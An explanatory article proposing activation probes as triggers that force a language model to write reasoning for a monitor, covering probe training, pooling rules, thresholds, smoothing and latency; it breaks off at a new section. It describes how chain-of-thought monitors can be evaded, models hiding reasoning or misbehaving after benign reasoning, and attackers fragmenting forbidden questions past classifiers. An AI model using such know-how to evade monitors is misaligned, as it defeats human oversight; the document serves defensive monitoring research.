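# Activation probes as low-latency triggers for forcing chain-of-thought in language models

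## What is the proposal, and why not make the model reason in text every time?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a running language model and estimates whether a request involves, for example, deception, a harmful purpose, a dangerous subject or a decision with grave consequences. One proposed use is to have the surrounding system make the model write out its reasoning before answering when the probe's score is high. A monitor (a second model or a person) then reads that reasoning and decides whether the answer goes through. Otherwise, the model answers immediately. Researchers have studied each part separately, but the combined system is still a proposal.

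Suppose a company lets a language model run commands on its servers. An employee says the disk is full and asks the model to delete the old backups. The model could reply with one short command. As it processes the request, a probe reads its internal activations and returns a score of 0.83 for high stakes. This is above the operator's threshold of 0.60, so the system requires the model to write out its reasoning before acting. The model writes that the folder named "old" also holds the only copy of last year's accounts, and that deleting the whole folder is the quickest way to free the space. The monitor reads this, holds the command and passes the case to an administrator. If the model had written that it had found a second copy of the accounts, the monitor could have released the command. A request for a birthday rhyme would have scored perhaps 0.02, and the model would have answered straight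 away.

### Tokens, activations and thinking modes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector, using what the layers below have computed for earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the top layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

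In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. The model already computes these activations to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. They call an interaction high-stakes when the context indicates that the model's output or action could have substantial real-world consequences, such as when someone asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. Tone is a poor guide to the stakes, and one of their low-stakes training examples is a furious complaint, with talk of starvation and agony, about friends who cannot agree where to have dinner.

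A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer or action. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, and many recent models can either do it or skip it. The thinking mode controls this choice. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a parameter that sets how many tokens the model may use for its chain of thought before the final answer. Some models have an on-off switch, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has high, medium and low settings, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepts a number of tokens. In forced reasoning, the surrounding system sets the thinking mode, regardless of what the model would have done by itself.

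### Hits and false alarms

For example, a probe might score four dangerous requests 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.55, it flags three of the four dangerous requests (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). With the threshold at 0.25, it flags all four dangerous requests, but the false-positive rate rises to 40%.

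AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine requests make 20 such pairs, and the dangerous request has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing at random would give about 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

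In use, though, a probe needs a single threshold, and most of the traffic it sees is harmless. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues catches 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 requests in 10,000 were high-stakes, that probe would catch 43 of them, miss 57, and flag 99 harmless requests. That many false alarms would be hard to justify in a filter that refuses service, but they are more tolerable in a trigger, because a wrongly flagged user only waits longer. The operator can therefore lower the threshold to catch more high-stakes requests. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about any detector that takes little compute and whose alarms lead only to a closer look.

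### Why a monitor would want the text

The best-known case for reading a model's reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Its starting point is that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company, probably take planning, which takes working memory.

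In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information moves up through the layers and never back down. A result from a late layer can re-enter an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then processes that token. A single pass therefore allows only a limited number of consecutive steps, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the text at some point. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use this text much as people do, and people can usually follow it. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

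This is an argument from necessity. They also make a weaker argument from propensity, that a model often reasons in writing even when it doesn't need to, which lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour.

The paper describes two limits. The text is an incomplete record of the computation, so a model may write harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part stays in its activations. Some dangerous actions also take little reasoning. The *Issue Brief* (January 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise states that monitoring works best on harms that need complex reasoning and will miss harms that do not.

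The trigger only matters for requests that the model would otherwise have answered directly, and a model that can answer directly mostly does not need to reason in text. The necessity argument therefore gives the trigger little support. It has to rely on the model's propensity to reason in text even when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues describe as not generally robust. They also warn that if a model has no reasoning training, a chain of thought elicited by a prompt is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. So the case for the trigger is stronger with a model trained to reason.

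A chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer, even when the model needs the chain of thought to reach that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models hard diagnosis tasks and kept only the answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a chain of thought. On one medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned it. Their explanation is that a model can need the text for one part of a task and handle another part outside it. For instance, it might convert laboratory values in the text and then account for the patient's age in a single pass. They expect monitoring to become reliable when what the monitor is meant to detect itself takes many consecutive steps, but they have not tested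 this.

The opportunity is also fragile. Training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good can teach a model to write presentable reasoning, and long reinforcement learning can pull the text away from ordinary English. A new architecture could let models do long reasoning without writing anything. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, collect recent signs that monitorability is declining. The clearest is OpenAI's disclosure that its flagship GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models and can do many more tasks with no chain of thought. Press reports point to a looped architecture, which OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra adds that the risk of the model evading a monitor may be largely confined to tasks that take less reasoning, which are the tasks where a trigger would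 most often have to switch reasoning on.

### Why only on demand

The obvious alternative is to make the model reason every time, which removes both the need for a probe and the risk that a dangerous request scores below its threshold. Anthropic's Claude comes close to this by default. According to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model almost always thinks at the "high" effort setting and may skip thinking on simple queries at lower settings. An operator whose model already reasons almost every time gains little from a trigger. The proposal is for systems that run with thinking off, or turned low, to save money and time.

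Skipping the reasoning can save many tokens. Ning and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, with thinking on and off. Kimi-K2.5, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, produced 8,900 tokens per problem with thinking and 2,400 without, with accuracies of 73.9% and 72.3%. Seed-OSS-36B went from 915 tokens to 13,500 when thinking was turned on, and its accuracy nearly doubled, from 27.0% to 51.5%. Qwen3.5-9B used three times as many tokens with thinking on and scored slightly worse. The number of extra tokens thus varies enormously between models, and more reasoning does not always improve accuracy. These are hard problems, so we can infer little from the results about how much thinking would help with a simple request, such as one for a recipe.

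Anthropic bills thinking tokens at the output-token rate, and the user waits while the model writes them. *MortalMATH* (2026), a benchmark in which people in an emergency ask mathematics questions, found that reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to produce an answer. In one of its scenarios, the person's parachute has failed. Delay can be dangerous, and a trigger that fires on high stakes will impose it on some of the people who most urgently need an answer.

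Some developers monitor all use where they think the risk warrants it. OpenAI does this for all use of Astra with tools in its external deployment, and says it takes significant compute. Making the model write out reasoning for a monitor to read would take additional compute on every request, including harmless ones.

Turning thinking off does not reliably stop a model from reasoning in text. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models an opening line saying that the thinking was finished. The models still reasoned in their answers in 42.6% of cases on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and in 9.4% on the easier MATH500. A monitor could read that text too, but it appears when the problem is hard, not necessarily when the request is dangerous.

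### Stakes and difficulty

Many systems already switch reasoning on and off, nearly all of them based on difficulty. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes a line of research in which the model learns to think on hard queries and answer easy ones directly. With one such method, *When2Think* (2026), the model thinks on a larger share of MATH500 problems as difficulty rises, and on every problem from two years of AIME papers. Other methods monitor uncertainty partway through an answer and switch to deeper reasoning when it rises. Claude's decision whether to think also depends on how complex the request is.

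*Self-Route* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is also one of these, and is the closest relative of the proposed trigger. The model first sketches an approach to the problem in a few tokens. A linear classifier then reads the activation of the last token and estimates the probability that the model can solve the problem with a short answer. If the probability is below a set threshold, the system switches to long reasoning. On Qwen3-8B this cut the average output from 2,851 tokens to 1,309, while accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.6%. The mechanism is most of the first half of the proposed loop, in which a classifier that takes little compute reads activations and turns reasoning on. But He and colleagues trained their classifier to predict whether the model would get the answer right, which doesn't account for what happens if someone acts on the answer.

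The difficulty of a request often doesn't match its stakes. A wrong answer to a hard olympiad problem does no harm. Deleting a folder or telling someone that two medicines are safe together takes only one line, but a mistake can have serious consequences. A system that reasons only about hard problems will skip these short requests, which the stakes-based trigger is meant to catch.

There are a few precedents for using risk to decide when a model should reason. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Later that month Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that a test of the system switched models message by message, much as ChatGPT already did for questions that need extra thought. OpenAI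 wanted better answers and did not present the switching as a way to give a monitor something to read. According to a trade report, TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*, the company later sent the sensitive parts to a fast model instead, so that replies would come quickly. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) trains a reasoning model to add a written safety analysis between its reasoning and its answer when a query looks risky or uncertain. This relies on the model to recognise the risk, whereas a probe leaves that decision to the system around the model.

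### What has to hold

If a dangerous request scores below the probe's threshold, the loop neither forces the model to reason nor reads its reasoning. The probe's true-positive rate is therefore the largest share of dangerous requests the loop can catch.

The switch then has to produce real reasoning. A model can instead justify an answer it has already chosen or write a few lines of filler, and either would pass a check that only tests whether the reasoning section contains text.

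The reasoning text must also provide useful information beyond what the monitor could get without it. The probe has already flagged the case as risky, and the monitor could inspect the proposed answer or command directly. One of Davies and Bearman's conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring is that the text must improve detection over watching actions alone. Here it must also improve on the probe's score, which takes almost no computation.

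Each stage misses some dangerous requests, and these losses compound. If a probe catches 43 of 100 dangerous requests, the model genuinely reasons about 80% of those, and the monitor detects the danger in 80% of that reasoning, the loop stops about 28 of the 100.

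## How does a probe turn activations into a trigger?

To build a probe, a developer collects dangerous and harmless texts, runs each one through the model and saves the activations. The developer then fits the probe by finding weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers in an activation high for the dangerous texts and low for the harmless ones. Fitting is quick. It is harder to choose good examples and to turn hundreds of scores, one for each token, into a single decision.

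### Collecting the examples

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training texts. When they just asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few words separated the two groups, and a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write several messages for each, in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and they discarded messages that it rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They then fitted a classifier that only counts words, and removed messages that it could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

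A probe trained on these labels learns to predict what GPT-4o would label high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found substantial agreement with the labels, in some cases higher than the agreement among the human annotators.

The harmless training examples need to be chosen as carefully as the dangerous ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If all their harmless examples had been small talk, a probe could have scored well by reacting to any mention of computer security. So they added "hard negatives", which are harmless requests about security, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or a request to check one's own code for vulnerabilities.

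### From an activation to a score

The developer then chooses a layer, usually by fitting a probe at several layers and comparing them on data held back from training. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing (2025) got the best results about three quarters of the way up GPT-4o. The best layer varies with the model and the task, but in both studies it was a middle or later layer rather than one of the first few.

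A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B holds 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe on that model consists of 8,192 weights and one constant.

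Logistic regression is the standard way to find w and b. It assigns a penalty of −log p to each dangerous example and −log(1 − p) to each harmless one, then finds the w and b that minimise the total. A dangerous example with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced linear probes, points out that this problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

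More elaborate probes lack this guarantee, and their quality depends partly on their random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starts and kept the version that did best on validation data, which is set aside for such choices.

### From many tokens to one decision

A message of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at the chosen layer, and therefore 200 scores. A pooling rule combines them into one.

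Suppose a message has three tokens and each activation has three numbers: (1, 2, 0.5), (2, 0, 1.5) and (0.5, 1, 0). Let w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1. The first token's score is 0.8×1 − 0.5×2 + 1.2×0.5 − 1 = −0.6. The other two tokens score 2.4 and −1.1.

The mean of these scores is 0.23, which gives p ≈ 0.56. The maximum is 2.4, which gives p ≈ 0.92. With the same message, the same weights and a threshold of 0.7, the trigger fires if the developer chose the maximum but not if they chose the mean.

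| Pooling rule | Combined score | Result here | p | Fires at 0.7? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | s₃ | −1.10 | 0.25 | no |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 | 0.23 | 0.56 | no |
| Maximum | largest of s₁, s₂, s₃ | 2.40 | 0.92 | yes |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 1 | Σ aₜsₜ, with aₜ proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) | 2.16 | 0.90 | yes |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 5 | same | 0.75 | 0.68 | no |
| Attention, q = (1, 0, 0) | Σ aₜ(v·hₜ) + b, with aₜ proportional to exp(q·hₜ) | 1.22 | 0.77 | yes |
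| Attention, q = (−1, 1, 0) | same | −0.69 | 0.33 | no |

The softmax-weighted mean gives high-scoring tokens more weight than a plain mean does, and the temperature, φ, controls how much more. The result moves toward the maximum score as φ falls and toward the plain mean as φ rises. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5.

In all of these rules except the attention probe, a token's weight depends on its position or its score. An attention probe learns the weights separately. It has two lists of numbers, a query q and a value v. The value does the work that w does in a linear probe, and the query determines how much each token counts:

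score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ) + b, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

The weights aₜ add up to 1. If v equals the old w in the example, the query (1, 0, 0) gives the second token 63% of the weight and the trigger fires. The query (−1, 1, 0) gives that token 3%, and the trigger does not fire. In practice, training sets the query and the value together.

McKenzie and colleagues show the values and weights that a real probe gives to the words in two prompts. In a prompt about laundering money, "money" and "launder" have high values and high weights, so the probe classifies the prompt as high-stakes. In the other prompt, "jammer" has a high value, but most of the weight goes to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. A learned query can pick up useful context, but it can also give too much weight to reassuring words and too little to an alarming one.

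In their comparison, the attention probe, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean performed best, with similar results, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The maximum did nearly as well as the best methods on a set of medical dialogues, possibly because a few specific words decide the stakes there. On GPT-4o, however, Tillman and Mossing found that averaging normalised activations over the whole passage did much worse than using the last token alone. No pooling rule is best everywhere, so a developer has to compare them on the model and concept in question. In very long inputs, a mean can dilute a short dangerous passage to almost nothing, and Kramár and colleagues designed further rules for that case.

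### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer runs the probe on validation data and decides which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With the change to 5, the type of probe they selected for further study missed 8.6% of short attack prompts instead of 16.7%, while its false alarm rate on ordinary coding prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%.

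Those weights suit a company that wants to avoid treating ordinary customers as attackers. False alarms matter less for a reasoning trigger, so its operator could lower the weight of 50 considerably.

An operator can also set the threshold to fit a compute budget, so that the probe flags a fixed share of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that blocks attempts to get weapons information out of Claude. When the system's probe flags an exchange, it sends the exchange to a larger classifier rather than blocking it. The probe flagged about 5.5% of real traffic in a month-long trial. An operator who has enough compute to force reasoning on one request in twenty could run a trigger at a similar rate.

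The score p usually overstates the probability that a real request is dangerous, because developers often train on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, as Tillman and Mossing did, while almost all real requests are harmless. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set and returns 0.7, which means odds of 7 to 3. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of 7 to 297, or a probability of about 2.3%. A trigger that only compares scores with a threshold can still work well, provided that the operator sets the threshold from measured error rates instead of choosing a value such as 0.5 or 0.7 by intuition.

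### When to read the score

A language model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first output token, so the operator can decide whether to force chain-of-thought before the user sees anything. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a score read at the end of the prompt can reflect the whole prompt but none of the answer. Such a score can catch a request for malware or a question about mixing medicines, but cannot catch a lie the model has yet to write or an instruction hidden in a web page it will open later.

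Some requests also become recognisable as attacks only once the model starts to answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question into fragments, scatter them through harmless-looking code and ask the model to reassemble them. They found that such attacks often become detectable when the reply begins, because the model has to put the question back together in its reply. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and leave open whether their probes could flag a response partway through.

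A probe can instead score every generated token. This can catch deception or harmful content as it emerges, but part of the answer has already been generated by then, and the user may have read it. Scoring every token also gives more chances for false alarms. If each token of a harmless 500-token answer had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, 39% of such answers would set off the trigger. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, but a threshold that works well for one score per request can be far too low for hundreds.

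Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, addressed a related problem in a fine-tuned classifier that scores text as it streams. Such a system cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer, so the outcome depends on the highest score reached so far. For part of the training, they evaluated the classifier on this running maximum, which teaches it to raise the score only when it is confident about the whole text.

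Training a probe to score each token is also difficult because the labels usually describe a whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two exchanges that share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half of the labels there are "harmful". They therefore weight the penalty at each token by the exponential of the score, so that tokens the probe already predicts are harmless add almost nothing to the total penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

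### Smoothing

Cunningham and colleagues also average the score over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot flag a whole text. In use they replace the window with an exponential moving average:

Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁

The system only has to store the previous value of E, whereas a window would need the last 16 scores. The weighted penalty and the smoothing each reduced the share of attacks that got through when tested separately, and the two together worked best.

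Suppose the trigger fires when p exceeds 0.7, and the scores have been steady at −1 when one token jumps to 2.4. Without smoothing, p reaches 0.92 and the trigger fires. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues use, the average rises only to 0.7, which gives p ≈ 0.67, so the trigger does not fire. If the next token also scores 2.4, the average reaches 1.55, p rises to 0.82 and the trigger fires. Averaging over a 16-token window instead would require nine tokens to score 2.4 before p passed 0.7.

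That strictness is a disadvantage if the dangerous text is short. A command that deletes a folder may take six or seven tokens, and a 16-token average could dilute its signal enough to miss it. An operator who wants to catch such commands needs a shorter window or a separate reading for actions.

The attention probe can run token by token, with the same amount of work for each token however long the text becomes. Each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, but Kramár and colleagues show that the system doesn't have to recompute them. It stores the current weighted average A and the sum Z of the exponentials so far. When a new token arrives, it adds exp(q·h) to Z, calculates the new token's share β = exp(q·h)/Z, and moves A towards the new token's value v·h by that share, giving A + β(v·h − A).

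### Before a tool call

When a model acts through tools, it first writes a call, such as a shell command, which the surrounding software then executes. The operator can read the probe between these two steps. In the example of the old backups, a reading after the prompt covers only the employee's request, while a reading just before the call runs also covers the exact folder the command would delete and anything the model has learned from earlier tool results. The software can hold the command, and the user will notice at most a pause. A reading at this point is too late to prevent harm from the model's words, or from a series of individually innocent calls if the earlier ones have already run.

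Reading the probe between a tool call and its execution fits the proposal well, but this timing has the least evidence. McKenzie and colleagues included conversations with tool use in their tests, but they scored each text as a whole and did not test this timing.

### Spending more computation

A plain probe uses only what the model already computes in normal operation. In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing tested two methods that use additional computation, comparing them on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

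In prompted probing, the system gives the model the conversation again as plain text, followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and reads the probe at the last token. The question prompts the model to gather the relevant information in one place. This method worked best when there were few training examples, and it generally held up well on new kinds of data, for example when a probe trained on English was tested on other languages. Asking the model the question and comparing how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No" also worked well, but with enough training data the probes could beat it, most clearly at detecting false answers.

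The drawback for a trigger is that it has to wait for a second pass over the conversation. Several questions (one about deception and one about weapons, for example) can share most of that pass if the question comes only at the end, and Tillman and Mossing found that this works almost as well as putting the question before the passage too. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model with an incentive to hide unsafe output might respond to the monitoring prompt by doing so, whereas a probe on the ordinary activations gives it no such cue.

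Their other method puts the extra computation into training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. Theirs had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active for any one token, and they trained it on more than 136 billion tokens. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and fitted a logistic regression on the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes. With plenty of labelled data this generally beat a plain probe, and they recommended it where a second pass would take too much computation. It did worse when they trained it on English and tested it on other languages. Combining it with prompted probing added little.

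*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2026) introduces a more recent detector, SIREN, which reads many layers at once. SIREN averages the activations over all tokens at every layer and fits a separate linear probe to each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Jiao and colleagues call the numbers in the activation that keep large weights "safety neurons". SIREN multiplies these by a factor between 0 and 1, depending on how well their layer's probe did on validation data, then joins them into one list and passes it to a small neural network.

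On seven harmful-content benchmarks, SIREN on Qwen3-4B reached an average F1 of 86.7, against 83.4 for a guard model that Alibaba's Qwen team had fine-tuned from the same base. F1 combines the share of harmful cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. With Llama-3.2-1B as the base, the scores were 85.7 and 70.7. The 4B guard model did better than SIREN on two of the seven benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of these benchmarks, which probably helped it. SIREN also beat the guard models on Think, a benchmark of harmful reasoning traces held out of training, and this result is more persuasive. It also worked on unfinished text without retraining, using the average over the tokens so far.

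The best single-layer probes on Qwen3-4B were in the middle of the model and reached an F1 of about 79, roughly eight points below SIREN. Some of this gap may come from SIREN's neural network, since the single-layer probes were linear. Cunningham and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the probe linear and varying only the number of layers. Their probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers missed more. Reading all the layers therefore seems worthwhile for a trigger that runs on the deployed model, where the activations already exist. SIREN was tested on base models of at most 8 billion parameters, so its results are not direct evidence of how well it would work as a trigger inside a much larger model.

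### Present in the activations, not necessarily used

If a probe works, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of text, but the model may not use that information. Alain and Bengio say that their probes only measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at a given layer. For instance, a probe might detect that a message comes from a child even though the model would have given an adult the same answer. Fitting a probe doesn't test whether the model uses the information. To find out, a researcher would have to change that part of the activation and see whether the answer changes.

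A probe may also separate examples using something other than the labeled concept. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but rated it as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency".

A trigger that looks for dangerous subjects in a prompt mostly needs to detect only that the subject is present. A request for malware is dangerous regardless of how the model uses that information. Deception is harder because a short story about a swindler also produces activations that represent deception, and the operator wants the trigger to fire only when the model itself is deceiving someone. A high score also doesn't predict what the model will write once the system makes it reason.

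## What happens once the probe fires, and has anyone built this?

When a probe's score crosses the threshold, the model is about to answer or has already started, and the system has to make it reason instead. Several methods can do this, and they differ in how much finished computation they waste and how long the user waits. The system also needs access to the model's activations, so only the model's developer, or someone running a model with published weights, can build the whole system. API customers can often turn thinking on, but they normally have no activations to probe.

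### What happens to the computation already done

As a model processes text, it stores two vectors for each token at each layer, called the key and the value, and uses them whenever a later token draws on an earlier one. These stored vectors make up the key-value cache, which stays valid as long as the earlier text does not change. If the system adds a sentence at the end of a prompt, the model only has to process that sentence, but changing a word at the start means processing everything after it again.

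The extra computation needed to force reasoning therefore depends partly on where the thinking setting sits in the prompt. With Qwen3 models, the software turns thinking off by putting an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's turn. It turns thinking on by leaving that section out, so the cache for everything before it remains usable. The gpt-oss models take their reasoning level from the system message, which comes first, so changing the level means processing nearly the whole prompt again. This matters little for a one-line question but a good deal for a coding agent that has accumulated 100,000 tokens of files and command output, especially if the trigger fires several times in one task.

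### Ways to force reasoning

The simplest method is to turn on the thinking mode of a hybrid model, which can answer either directly or after reasoning. The developer has already trained the model to reason in this mode. If the probe fires at the end of the prompt, the model has not yet written any of its answer, so at worst the system processes the prompt again. The operator should check whether the setting guarantees reasoning, because at Claude's lower effort settings, for example, the model might skip thinking on a request to delete a folder because the request seems simple.

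An operator who controls the exact tokens can instead insert the marker that opens a reasoning section and let the model continue from there. On many open models, the thinking mode does little more than this. Inserting the marker directly can also start reasoning mid-turn, such as just before a tool call, although a model trained to reason only at the start of a turn may do it badly there. The model may also close the section immediately, leaving it empty. The software can block the closing marker until the model has written, say, 200 tokens, but the model may fill them with repetition if it has nothing to add.

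A reflection prompt is an ordinary instruction, such as a request to work through the consequences before answering. It works on models that have no thinking mode, and because it goes at the end of the prompt, the whole cache can be reused. The software must separate the reasoning from the answer before displaying either to the user. The wording is harder to get right. An instruction that names the danger, such as by asking whether the answer would deceive anyone, reveals to the model what the monitor is meant to detect. Tillman and Mossing raised this worry about monitoring prompts in general, and it is more serious here because the model is about to write the text that the monitor will check. A neutral instruction to think carefully reveals less, but it may produce reasoning that never addresses the danger.

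If the probe fires partway through an answer, the system can stop the model, delete the draft from its context and start again with thinking on. It can reuse the cache for the prompt but loses the computation spent on the draft. The system could save that computation by keeping the draft and inserting the reasoning after it, but the model would then reason with its partial answer still in context, and would probably tend to defend that answer or simply continue it.

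When the system removes the draft from the model's context, it should save a copy for the monitor, because the draft is the best available record of what the model would have done without forced reasoning. In the example of the old backups, suppose the draft began a command to delete the whole folder, and the new answer asks the employee for confirmation first. The monitor can use that difference as evidence even if the new reasoning never mentions the earlier plan.

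### How long the user waits

Suppose a model takes half a second to process a prompt and then writes 50 tokens a second. The forced reasoning is 600 tokens long, the answer is 200, and the monitor takes one second to process the reasoning. The software holds back the answer until the monitor has finished.

| Method | Work thrown away | Time until the first approved words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer, no trigger | none | 0.5 s |
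| Thinking mode, set at the end of the prompt | a few tokens | 13.5 s |
| Thinking mode, set at the start of the prompt | the processed prompt | 14.0 s |
| Reflection prompt at the end | none | about 13.5 s |
| Stop after 100 tokens, keep the draft, reason | none | 15.5 s |
| Stop after 100 tokens, discard the draft, restart | 100 tokens | 15.5 s |

Writing the reasoning takes 12 of these seconds whichever method the operator chooses, so a faster probe would not noticeably shorten the wait on flagged requests. Its speed matters for all the other requests, which have to pass the probe before getting a direct answer.

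If the probe can fire partway through an answer, the software can display text a few tokens behind the probe, so the user sees less of any draft that is withdrawn. Holding back the whole direct answer would keep the draft hidden, but then no user could read the answer as the model writes it, even though the great majority of users make harmless requests.

The operator also has to decide what the monitor must read before any output is released. If it only needs to read the reasoning, it can do so while the model writes the answer, which adds little delay. But a model can reason sensibly and then act differently. For example, it might conclude that it should ask before deleting anything, then issue the delete command anyway. Having the monitor read the finished answer as well would add four more seconds here. For a tool call the extra delay is tiny because a command is only a few tokens long,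 so the operator has little reason to let one run before the monitor has read it.

If the operator doesn't hold the answer for the monitor, the user waits only for the reasoning, but the monitor can't raise an alarm until afterwards. This may be acceptable when the danger builds up over many steps, but it can't stop a single harmful reply or command.

### The loop, with a place for doubt

The full procedure for one request could look like this:

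```
process the prompt and read the probe

if the prompt's score is below the prompt threshold:
    stream the answer, a few tokens behind the probe
    hold every tool call until the probe has scored it
    if nothing passes the answer or tool-call threshold:
        finish normally and stop here
    stop the model
    save the draft for the monitor; delete it from the model's context

force reasoning, then write a new answer; release nothing
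verdict = monitor(request, draft if any, reasoning, new answer)

if verdict is "unsure":
    verdict = stronger monitor(same material, plus files and logs)

if verdict is "safe":       release the answer
if verdict is "dangerous":  block the answer and record the case
if verdict is "unsure":     hold a tool call for a person;
                            in a chat, send a cautious fixed reply
```

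The prompt, the answer and the tool call have separate thresholds, since the probe scores an answer hundreds of times and the prompt only once. The monitor has to judge the new answer, which does not go back to the probe. A high-stakes request is still high-stakes after the model has thought about it, so the probe would often fire again and the system could loop. Reasoning about a danger may also raise the score just because the text now discusses the danger.

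Having the model reason again whenever the monitor gives an uncertain verdict weakens the check. If the monitor wrongly passes a dangerous case 20% of the time, a system that allows up to five independent attempts will pass that case 67% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, but retrying still selects for reasoning that gets past the monitor. It is better to use the extra computation to run a stronger monitor with more evidence. In the backup example, if the model claims to have found a second copy of the accounts, the stronger monitor could check the disk for it.

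Some cases will remain unclear, and a person will have to review them. In the earlier example, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe flags 142 of 10,000 requests. If the monitors left a tenth of those unresolved, a service with a million requests a day would have about 1,400 to review. Holding a request until someone reviews it is a sensible default for deleting files or sending money, where a delay rarely does much damage. Someone who asks what to do about an overdose cannot wait for a reviewer, so the fixed reply would at least have to give an emergency number.

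### Probes that change the answer

Several published systems use a probe to change what a model does next. Most act directly on the output, without a written reasoning step.

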